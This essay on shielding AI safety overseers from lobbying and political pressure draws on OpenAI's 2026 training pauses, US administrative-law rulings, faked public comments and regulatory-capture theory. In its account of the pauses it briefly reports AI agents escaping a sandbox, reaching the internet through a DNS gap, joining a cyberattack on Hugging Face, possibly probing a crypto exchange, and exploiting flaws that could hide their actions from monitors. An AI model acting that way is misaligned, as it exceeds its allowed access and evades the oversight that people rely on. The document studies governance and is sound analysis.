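# Protecting the people who make AI safety decisions from lobbying, publicity and political pressure

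## Who makes AI safety decisions and who tries to sway them

An AI safety decision is a decision to train an AI model further, release it, restrict its use or shut it down. At the end of 2026, fairly few people make these decisions for the most capable models: executives and directors at the companies that build them, officials at a few public agencies, and researchers at outside groups that test models by invitation. An overseer is any person or body with a formal say in such a decision. A release decision is the narrower choice to deploy a model, hold it back or withdraw it.

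Companies, investors, politicians, employees and campaigners all have reasons to want particular outcomes from these decisions. Much of what they do to influence them is ordinary argument, and an overseer who ignored it would make worse decisions. Influence is improper when it works through something other than evidence or argument relevant to the criteria the overseer must apply, such as a threat to someone's job. Such a threat is equally improper whether it keeps a safe model off the market or gets a dangerous one released.

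### Who can order a stop

Some people inside an AI company can stop a model, but their power to do so rests on the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. Under it, an internal group of managers called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but cannot order a stop. The company's leadership can, and it approves or rejects the group's recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could also delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

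A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under Californian and European law. It requires OpenAI to add further safeguards before releasing a model whose remaining risk exceeds the level the company itself judges acceptable. The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) pointed out, although the EU AI Act requires frontier model developers to have a policy of this kind.

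Among public bodies, the European Commission has the strongest powers. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets it conduct its own evaluation of a general-purpose model. Article 93 lets it request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They apply to models on the European market, and the listed measures do not expressly include halting a training run.

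The two American state laws are mostly about disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither law requires developers to get a licence before releasing a model. A state official who reads an alarming incident report can pursue the company for breaking its disclosure duties, but cannot switch the model off.

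CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (called CAISI until autumn 2026), has no power to compel anyone. It works with companies that take part voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and critics question its independence from the White House. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the wider federal review process as voluntary too, with its details unpublished. In August 2026 lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), which suggests they thought existing powers fell short.

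Outside evaluation groups can only report what they find. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first "embedded" assessors, who examine models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and publication. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes an earlier pilot review by METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, which shows both the value and the limits of this kind of access. The reviewers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let AI agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not yet verified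 the fixes.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

One stop-and-restart decision shows how these powers fit together in practice. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training was working on a search task. It was supposed to have no live internet, only a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, the service that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use, and through it sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then decided, in words quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. (Inference is simply running a model; tool use means letting it act through software.)

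This was OpenAI's second training pause in three months. In July, thousands of its agents had broken out of their test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its controls. Kahn (2026) observed in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the September escape suggested the tighter controls were not enough.

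OpenAI's statement attributes both steps to "we" and names no officer or committee. Under the company's own rules, the leadership makes decisions of this size and the board's committee oversees them. It is not clear from what OpenAI has made public whether the directors ordered the pause, approved it or heard about it afterwards. The news reports mention no order from a regulator.

OpenAI set two conditions for restarting training. It had to confirm that the gap was closed and do more red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break its own defences. For the red-teaming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. According to Reuters, the agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, about three weeks too late for anyone outside the company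 to argue beforehand that the conditions had not been met.

The pause looks respectable as engineering, since the company stopped, set its conditions before restarting, and found real flaws while meeting them. It is less convincing as oversight, because the company that wanted to resume also wrote the conditions, ran the tests and judged the results. There was also no settled standard for documenting safety. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but a framework to codify the practice was still in preparation. The restart did not require a second body's agreement, which could have been a check if someone had pressured the people making the decision.

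### Who applies pressure, and by what route

During those eleven days, lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. President Trump told reporters that the US was not going to be "putting on brakes", and said those who wanted a slowdown "want to stop our progress" because the country was ahead of China.

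| Who applies pressure | Usual direction | Main routes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Towards release, with exceptions | Control of access to models and data; lobbying money; framing |
| Investors | Towards release | Money; threats to directors' and executives' posts |
| Employees | Both | Internal objections; resignations; publicity |
| Governments | Both | Budgets; appointments and dismissals; framing |
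| Rival firms | Mostly towards release | Competition for customers and money |
| Safety campaigners | Towards delay or a stop | Publicity; lobbying; framing |

Unlike others who try to sway these decisions, developers control access to their models. A public tester or outside evaluator who depends on a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the company never makes a threat. But developers sometimes support stronger oversight. OpenAI urged policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment.

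Investors and employees can put pressure on a board by threatening the company itself. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. The decision was about a person rather than a model, but directors of AI companies know how it ended. By 2026 staff were pushing for more caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, linked the company's more cautious mood to resignations and to viral warnings from former researchers. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), OpenAI also delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of researchers' concerns, and announced the delay a day before a White House meeting of AI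 executives.

Employees are awkward to classify because some are also overseers. A safety researcher may object to a release as part of the job, then resign publicly when the objection fails. Internal overseers can also lose their posts when the company reorganises. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

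Governments control budgets and appointments. CAISSI's director held the job for only days in April 2026 before being fired, and the replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News gave no reason for either departure, so neither is evidence of improper influence on any test result, but a successor will know that both predecessors left quickly.

Rival firms can apply pressure without contacting anyone, just by releasing a competing system. OpenAI's rules say it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Holding back alone puts a company at a disadvantage. After the July incident, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Altman responded in a staff meeting that September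 by discussing a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, which would ease some of the pressure on all of them if the rivals agreed.

Campaigners have less money than the companies and rely more on publicity. One of their better tactics is to cite a developer's own published promises. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to "halt further development" of any model that reaches Critical, its highest risk level, until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, safety experts argued in the press that the company might already have crossed that threshold. Such arguments bear directly on the criterion the overseer is supposed to apply, even though they are made publicly and embarrass the company.

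### Why these decisions are exposed

A campaign to change a decision about releasing an AI system may need to persuade only one chief executive or a handful of directors, while a campaign to change a statute has to persuade a legislature. Having so few decision-makers makes persuasion easier. It also makes retaliation easier, because people know who made the decision.

The stakes give each side an excuse for rough methods. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model. Someone who accepts them may feel entitled to frighten a director into a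 pause, while someone who thinks a pause would hand the lead to China may feel just as entitled to get that director replaced.

Decisions to stop a training run are made much faster than decisions to restart one. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they must pause the run. By November the company had a system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Stops this fast are hard to lobby against because nobody outside knows in time. The restart is more vulnerable, since pressure has days to build and idle computers cost money every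 hour. Eleven days is also very little time for an outside body to assemble a review.

The evidence seldom settles the matter either. OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better techniques may later draw out more. To decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, the company makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is probably the honest way to do it, but an overseer under pressure can shift the finding slightly in response without contradicting any result, and perhaps without noticing. With a numerical limit, the overseer would at least have to overrule it openly.

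Finally, the developer holds most of the facts, so an overseer outside the company often cannot tell whether a reassuring account leaves something out. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI itself determined that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI also wrote the public account of the September escape. Kahn noted that it was unclear whether that account covered everything, because Transluce had reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not replied to questions about it.

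### Evidence from other fields

Few studies have tested safeguards for the people who oversee AI. Their decisions are few and mostly private, and nobody can rerun the September pause with a better-protected board to see whether the restart date changes. Most of the evidence therefore comes from research on jurors, judges, drug regulators, central bankers and the committees that monitor clinical trials.

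None of these is a close match for AI oversight. Jurors in an experiment are usually lay people who judge one case between strangers, whereas an AI overseer is often a specialist who deals with the same few companies for years. A drug company has a strong reason to win over the regulator because it cannot sell a new medicine in the US without approval, but an AI developer that dislikes CAISI can decline to take part. Economists can compare central banks across many countries and decades and check the result against inflation, but no comparable figure shows whether a release decision was good. A clinical trial normally fixes its main outcome before the first patient enrols, while the tests for AI models change as the models do.

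The mechanisms seen in other fields probably apply to AI safety decisions better than the measured effect sizes do. People who fear losing their jobs, or who hear from only one side, are likely to behave in similar ways whether they are deciding about a drug or an AI model. If news coverage shifts verdicts in a mock trial by some number of percentage points, that is a reason to expect some shift among AI overseers, but a poor basis for predicting its size.

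## Telling legitimate input from improper influence

To shield overseers is to restrict how outsiders can reach them while they decide. The argument for doing it has four premises:

1. Overseers have the job of applying stated criteria.
2. Only evidence and argument bearing on those criteria should move them.
3. Influence campaigns, meaning organised efforts by outsiders to change a decision, often move them by other means.
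4. Shielding removes more distortion than information.

Critics of secrecy dispute the last of these, because shielding overseers also keeps them from hearing things they should. The other three depend on what an overseer's job is and what happens to people who hold it. American judges have worked on both questions for decades, in disputes over cake mix, a bridge and coal smoke.

### What the criteria settle

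AI overseers have stated criteria, but they are loose. OpenAI, for instance, uses holistic judgment to decide which risk level a model has reached. CAISSI approves nothing, so its only criteria are those of sound measurement. The looser the criteria, the more an outsider can present as relevant, and the harder it is to show that any particular message was improper.

Counting only evidence and argument as legitimate input is a problem when a decision depends on values. No test result can settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting for faster medical research. People who would bear the risk have a claim to be heard on that question, even if all they can offer is a preference.

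I think this objection is right about choosing the criteria and wrong about applying them.

Once a limit has been set, wanting a different one is a reason to amend it openly for every developer, not to find that a model falls under the limit when it doesn't. This distinction is hard to maintain at an AI company because the same leadership can both set the limit and judge whether a model falls under it.

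### Three American rulings

The strictest American rule concerns ex parte contact, which is communication with a decision-maker about a pending case without the other parties' knowledge. Section 557(d) of the *Administrative Procedure Act* covers proceedings in which a federal agency must hold a formal hearing. Interested outsiders and the officials likely to take part in the decision may not communicate privately about the merits of the case. An official who receives such a message must put it and any reply on the public record, and must write a memorandum of anything spoken. A party that knowingly broke the rule may have to show why it should not lose its case as a result. The ban begins, at the latest, when the agency gives notice of the hearing, or sooner for anyone who knows that a notice is coming.

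Influence can be improper even when it is public. In 1952 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, accused the flour company Pillsbury of breaking merger law by buying two competitors. In June 1955, while the case was pending, senators questioned the commission's chairman, Edward Howrey, about it at a hearing. They thought a large enough market share should be enough to condemn a merger, and they objected to the commission's insistence on studying the wider industry. Howrey announced during the questioning that he would withdraw from the case. The commission ordered Pillsbury to give up the companies in 1960. Of the four commissioners who took part in that decision, two had attended the hearing with Howrey and a third had been an assistant to someone who did.

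In *Pillsbury Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1966), a federal appeals court vacated the commission's order because senators had questioned officials about how they were deciding the pending case. This deprived Pillsbury of the appearance of an impartial tribunal. Chief Judge Tuttle accepted that Congress may criticise an agency's policy, and that the senators may have meant no harm. The case went back to the commission some fifteen years after the mergers.

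*D.C. Federation of Civic Associations v. Volpe* (1971), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, involved an open threat. Representative Natcher wanted a new bridge over the Potomac and publicly promised to hold up money for the city's subway until work on the bridge was under way. Transportation Secretary Volpe approved the bridge in August 1969. According to the trial judge, Volpe testified that he based the decision on the merits and "not solely" on the political pressure. The trial judge thought that was enough, but the appeals court held that the approval would be invalid if the pressure had contributed even in part. It told Volpe to decide again using only the statute's criteria.

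The court also ruled out the defence that rejecting the bridge would mean losing the subway. The statute allowed a road through parkland only if there was no prudent alternative, and losing the subway would have weighed heavily against any alternative. The judges refused to consider that loss because the people who wanted the bridge were responsible for it. Otherwise, anyone with enough power could make their own threat a relevant consideration.

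The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). In 1979 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was setting a limit on sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power stations. After the public comment period closed, the EPA accepted almost 300 more written submissions and took part in nine disputed meetings, some of them with the coal industry or its allies in the Senate. It had earlier circulated a draft with a lower ceiling, but settled on 1.2 pounds per million British thermal units of heat. The environmental group EDF, which wanted 0.55, blamed an "ex parte blitz".

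The court upheld the rule. It read the bridge case as letting courts overturn a rule because of congressional pressure only if the pressure was intended to make the agency decide on irrelevant factors and actually affected the decision. Senator Robert Byrd, the majority leader, had argued strongly for coal, but his arguments concerned the substance of the rule. The judges found no persuasive evidence that either condition was met.

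These cases give some evidence that campaigns influence overseers by improper means. Volpe had good reason to deny that the threat mattered, but apparently did not fully deny it. Howrey told a House subcommittee that he could no longer be judicial about the case after defending its reasoning to the Senate. But people sue over the most blatant episodes, so lawsuits cannot show how often improper influence occurs.

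### Four tests, and a case that each gets wrong

A test would be easier for an overseer to apply if it didn't require working out why a message had its effect. It could be based on who is speaking, what they say, whether they say it on the record, or whether the message works by threat or reward.

Judging input by who offers it would mean discounting anyone with a stake in the result. At an EPA meeting in April 1979, the National Coal Association presented its own figures on how much coal a tighter limit would affect. The association had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but its figures were within five percentage points of the agency's. If the EPA had ignored interested parties, it would have lost a sound check on its own work. An AI overseer that ignored them would lose most of its evidence, because the developer holds it.

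The senators' questions in the Pillsbury case were improper because the senators belonged to a body with power over the commissioners' pay and tenure, and the case was still open. A test based on content would have cleared the senators, since they asked about the correct reading of merger law, which was the issue the commission had to decide.

If the test were openness, they would pass too, as would Natcher, who made the subway threat in public. But a White House briefing on the coal rule would fail because the EPA never logged it, even though the court found it lawful.

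A test that looks for threats and rewards would catch Natcher but miss the senators, who threatened nobody. It would also flag some proper warnings. For example, California's attorney general could warn a developer that it will be penalized for hiding a critical incident. This is a threat, but it concerns a duty the developer already has.

| Contact | Who is speaking | What is said | On the record | Threat or reward | What the court held |
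|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal association's data for the EPA | Object | Allow | Allow | Allow | Lawful |
| Senators' questions to the FTC chairman | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Improper |
| Natcher's threat over subway money | Allow | Object | Allow | Object | Volpe must decide again |
| Unlogged White House briefing | Allow | Allow | Object | Allow | Lawful |

The senators' questions pass all four tests, so combining the tests would not help. The tests are better used as warning signs, and none of them accounts for the kind of decision pending.

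### Judging one case and writing a general rule

The senators could have asked Howrey much the same questions about future merger policy without invalidating any order. In the coal case, the D.C. Circuit explained why people who write general rules should stay easier to reach. They are unelected, so their legitimacy depends partly on listening to the public their rules will bind. They also need information from the industry and, later, its cooperation.

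Someone judging a single case must decide it on evidence the parties had a chance to answer. A company may lose its business because of one private remark that nobody could rebut. A party who complains of pressure therefore has less to prove. The D.C. Circuit noted in the bridge case that, in judicial decisions, the appearance of pressure may be as objectionable as the reality. Pillsbury did not have to prove that any commissioner had changed a vote.

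An agency cannot avoid the stricter standard just by calling its decision a rule. In the 1950s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) treated the assignment of a television channel to a city as rule-making. An executive with an interest in the result had taken each commissioner to lunch and given them all turkeys two years in a row. A court vacated the decision despite the rule-making label.

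A release decision looks more like judging a case, because it concerns one model from one developer, depends on disputed facts about what the model can do, and applies a threshold that ought to exist beforehand. The closest equivalent in American administrative law is probably an application for an initial licence. Section 557(b) groups these applications with rule-making only to let agencies take short cuts in drafting the decision. The ban on ex parte contact still applies to them wherever the law requires a formal hearing.

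Unlike a contested licence case, which has rival applicants or objectors, a company's internal release meeting may include nobody who speaks for people outside the company. The American ban applies to federal agencies in formal hearings, so it does not cover these meetings. Companies would have to adopt a similar rule voluntarily, or legislators would have to impose one.

Setting the thresholds is much closer to writing a rule. It involves values and affects everyone, so the people doing it should hear from anyone who wants to speak. It makes sense to consult widely while drafting the thresholds, then tightly limit contact once a particular model is up for decision. OpenAI's freedom to adjust its requirements after a rival's release makes this harder, because the company can change the rule while it is deciding on a model.

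### A public log of contacts

A complete ban on private contact would be hard to keep at a company whose directors also have to deal with its investors and executives. A public log is a milder safeguard. The overseer records each approach about a pending decision so that others can respond to it.

The coal case shows how such a log can fail. The EPA announced its final standards on 25 May 1979. It never logged two of the nine disputed meetings, and it entered four others on 30 May or 1 June, too late for anyone to respond. One of the late entries, about a meeting with Senator Byrd and the coal association, was 49 words long, and the court called it "not very informative".

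For a release decision, the log entries would have to be informative and appear before the decision. A useful entry would identify the person, the model and the request, and include any facts supplied and any mention of money, jobs or computing power. A campaigner's call to a director would be logged the same way as an investor's. The overseer's written reasons could then rest only on the log and the test results, much as the Clean Air Act barred the EPA from relying on information outside its public docket.

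That last requirement does not address pressure that comes without factual claims. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that undisclosed prodding from a president might produce a different rule that the record would still support. Release decisions that rest on holistic judgment are very vulnerable to such pressure. The log therefore has to include contacts in which the outsider supplied no information.

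### Employees, campaigners and investors

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately. More than 1,200 people signed, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Korbak, Wang and Balesni reported that 394 of them were OpenAI employees in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them.

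Company leaders were among the signers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition was legitimate input, whether or not the policy is a good one, because it was addressed to a government, concerned general policy, and did not ask for a decision on any model. The signatures are also modest evidence about the risk, since the signers see the systems up close. But the 394 signers are colleagues who endorsed the same paragraph, so their signatures count for less than 394 independent judgments would.

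The case would be harder if the same employees had told OpenAI's board that they would resign unless it held back a particular model. A resignation threat shows that people mean what they say, which the board should want to know. It also gives the board more to lose by disagreeing with them, as OpenAI's directors learned in 2023. The board should weigh the employees' reasons and try to disregard what it could lose, though this is hard to do.

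*The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's first public sale of shares opened. The sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, the centre's own newsletter. The odd mixture of signers listed by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’* included Nobel and Turing laureates and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos.

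People about to buy shares have good reason to ask whether a company's safety claims are true, and telling them is useful before the sale, even though the timing makes the statement look like an attempt to hurt the company financially. Readers can check the charge about weakened pledges against Anthropic's published documents, but "reckless" is the signers' judgement. Some signers run AI businesses, which is a reason to check the charge more carefully but not to dismiss it. The statement contained no request to hold back any model. It would have become improper if the organisers had offered to drop it in exchange for a delayed release.

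An Anthropic director could still react to it badly, for instance by delaying a safe model to protect the share price. That decision would be wrong even though nobody outside had behaved improperly. The judges in the bridge case took a similar view when they made no finding against Natcher and put the duty on Volpe.

The bridge case is also the best guide to judging pressure from an investor who controls computing power. Suppose a cloud company with a large stake in a developer tells the developer's board to release a model by March or lose access to chips. The threat has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. A director might reply that losing the chips would cripple the company's safety research, so releasing the model is prudent. This reply repeats the subway argument and fails for the same reason.

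Investors are entitled to decide where their money goes, and a board has to consider the company's finances, but it should do so separately from the finding on risk. The same applies to an investor who threatens to withhold chips unless the company stops training.

### Faked public comments

Public comments are supposed to be the open, legitimate way to influence a rule, which gives people a reason to fake them. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021). One was submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier, according to an excerpt from the investigators' report in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*.

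Fake comments came from both sides. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) attributes 8.5 million comments for repeal to "lead generators", contractors that major internet providers paid more than $4 million in total. Another 7.7 million, against repeal, apparently came from a single 19-year-old student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. Investigators found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud and did not find that they had broken New York law, but Law&Crime quotes the investigators' report as saying that the providers' conduct "raises serious concerns".

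Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, pointed out that investigators had caught these fakes because they were crude, and warned that AI would produce convincing ones. Four years later, Southern California's air-quality agency was considering rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 opposing comments arrived through CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation reprinted by Government Technology. Canary Media reported that a public affairs consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick. The board rejected the rules in June 2025 by seven votes to five.

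It is not clear how many of these comments were fake. According to a press release from environmental and health advocates carried by CleanTechnica (2026), agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed commenters, and at least three said they had not written. Without the sample size, we can't estimate what share of the comments were fake. A resident who approves a letter drafted by AI is also a real commenter, though the letter may not be very informative. It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the result. Government Technology says they "may have swayed" the board, while Planning Magazine is firmer about their effect on the vote but says only that AI "may have helped" write them.

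Faked comments pass most of the tests because they are on topic, in the public record and free of threats. They mislead overseers about who is speaking and how many people agree, so they work best on overseers who count comments. A board that received twenty thousand copies of one argument and answered it on its merits would lose little if every copy turned out to be fake. If the number of objectors matters to the decision, staff should contact a random sample of them before the vote and publish how many confirm that they wrote their comments.

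## Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the process by which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. It is slower than faked comments, which can distort one vote, and does more lasting damage. A captured official may never receive an improper message about any particular case, so a contact log could stay almost empty while the official's decisions increasingly favor the industry.

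People on every side of AI policy accuse each other of regulatory capture. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, accused those who warn about AI of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. On this view, large developers use safety rules to shut out small ones. Critics of the companies more often mean that lobbying has produced weak rules or none. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a tactic in which an industry complains of capture to fight regulation it dislikes.

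### Money, information and outlook

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of material capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Industries want things that only a government can provide, such as barriers against new competitors, and they offer votes and money in return. One of Stigler's examples was the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. States where farmers owned many lorries tended to allow heavier loads. Limits were tighter where railways ran mostly short routes, on which lorries could compete with them.

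The public tends to lose such contests because each person has little at stake, which Engstrom (2013) treats as central to the classic theory. Suppose a rule costs one developer $500 million and is worth two dollars to each of 300 million people. The rule is worth having because its benefits total $600 million, but only the developer has a reason to hire lobbyists.

Informational capture can occur without any payment. A regulator who learns about a technology mainly from the companies that make it will tend to see the problems those companies see and miss the ones they leave out. AI overseers are highly vulnerable to this because they get most of their facts from developers.

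The legal scholar James Kwak added a third route to capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they look up to, and people in their social networks. According to ProMarket, Kwak argued that American financial regulators had come to believe before the 2008 crisis that deregulation served the public. Cultural capture is hard to prove because a captured regulator may say exactly the same things as one persuaded by good arguments.

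Many people who can judge a frontier model have worked at a developer or have friends who work at one. Cultural capture could therefore make an AI tester too trusting of developers, or too alarmed if the tester's friends and heroes are safety researchers who expect catastrophe.

### Why a good salary is not enough

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a formal model of material capture in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). A simplified version fits an AI release quite well. An official tests an AI model and sometimes finds proof that it is dangerous. The official can report the proof or hide it, but cannot forge it. A report would cost the developer Δ, for example by delaying the release, so the developer would spend up to Δ to keep the official quiet.

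Most of that spending would be wasted. Bribery is a crime, so the developer has to rely on favours that are legal or hard to trace, such as the prospect of a well-paid job. Let k be the value that reaches the official for each dollar the developer spends. The developer's best offer is then worth kΔ to the official. To be sure of a report, the public must arrange for the official to gain at least that much by reporting:

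s ≥ kΔ

If the delay would cost $500 million and k is 0.02, so that two cents of each dollar reach the official, the official must gain at least $10 million from reporting. That is fifty times a salary of $200,000, and the salary normally doesn't even count towards s, because the official receives it whether or not the bad news comes out. Only penalties for being caught hiding something and rewards that depend on reporting count.

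The figure of 0.02 is an illustration, and nobody has measured k for AI officials. The model also leaves out conscience, so it measures how large the temptation is but not how many officials would give in. Plenty of them would report a dangerous AI system without any reward.

A government could in theory offer the $10 million. But AI test results are open to interpretation, unlike the unforgeable proof in the model, so a large payment for each alarming report would give officials a reason to write alarming reports.

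Reducing k or letting more people see the evidence is cheaper. If ten officials hold the proof and any of them can report it, the developer has to pay all ten to stay silent out of the same $500 million. Split equally, that is at most $50 million each.

| Value reaching officials per dollar spent (k) | Officials holding the proof | Gain each needs from reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | $10 million |
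| 0.02 | 10 | $1 million |
| 0.002 | 1 | $1 million |
| 0.002 | 10 | $100,000 |

Spreading the evidence among officials only helps against favours that the developer must pay for separately for each official. A single threat to close the agency frightens all ten officials. Cultural capture can also affect them all together, particularly if they trained in the same place.

Laffont and Tirole mainly emphasize reducing what a firm can gain from capturing its regulator. For AI, this could mean releasing a model in stages, so that one bad finding delays a risky feature instead of blocking the whole product. The developer would then have less to gain from hiding the finding.

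The same calculation applies to pressure to stop a model. A company that would earn $500 million from a competitor's delay could reward an official for hiding evidence that the competitor's model is safe.

### What counts as proof

An industry can have a motive to capture its regulator without having done so. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a demanding standard for proving capture because most people who allege it make little effort to establish a cause. Their definition, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation be "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through "the intent and action of the industry itself".

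Someone who alleges capture has to say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour. They must also show that the industry intended this change and did something that could plausibly have caused it.

The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that it could be inferred from the statutes Congress has passed. That works better for drugs than for AI, on which Congress has passed few laws. For a release decision, the developer's published risk threshold could serve instead, since the company chose it before knowing which models would exceed it.

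Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter wrote that it is "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional", disputing an older view that powerful firms always buy their regulators. A regulator can favour an industry somewhat and still do more good than harm, in which case finding some capture is a reason to repair the agency rather than abolish it.

The definition of regulatory capture covers only influence by the regulated industry. An agency that ignored good evidence to please safety campaigners would not count as captured, even though the influence on it would be just as improper.

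### Two studies of AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and other experts at think tanks and advocacy groups about industry influence on American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 and did not invite anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Interviewees saw a list of ways an industry might influence policy, could add to it, and said which ways mattered most.

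Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10 and information management in 9. Media influence and cultural capture through status each came up in 7.

Most interviewees nonetheless thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. They worried mainly about weak regulation or no regulation, which is the opposite of Sacks's complaint. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm came up in a majority of interviews, so anyone claiming that policy no longer served the public interest would have met disagreement about what the public interest was.

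The interviews help identify where to look, but they cannot show how often a tactic succeeds. Showing people a list of tactics probably raised the counts for those on it. Wei and colleagues left out bribes and private threats because they considered them less relevant in the United States, so the fact that threats seldom appear in the results is not evidence that they are rare. The study also reflects conditions in early 2024, before the election spending and federal policy changes that followed.

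In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from private meetings to the funding of research, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common arguments that the articles reported in defence of such conduct were that regulation stifles innovation (16% of articles) and that it is red tape (15%).

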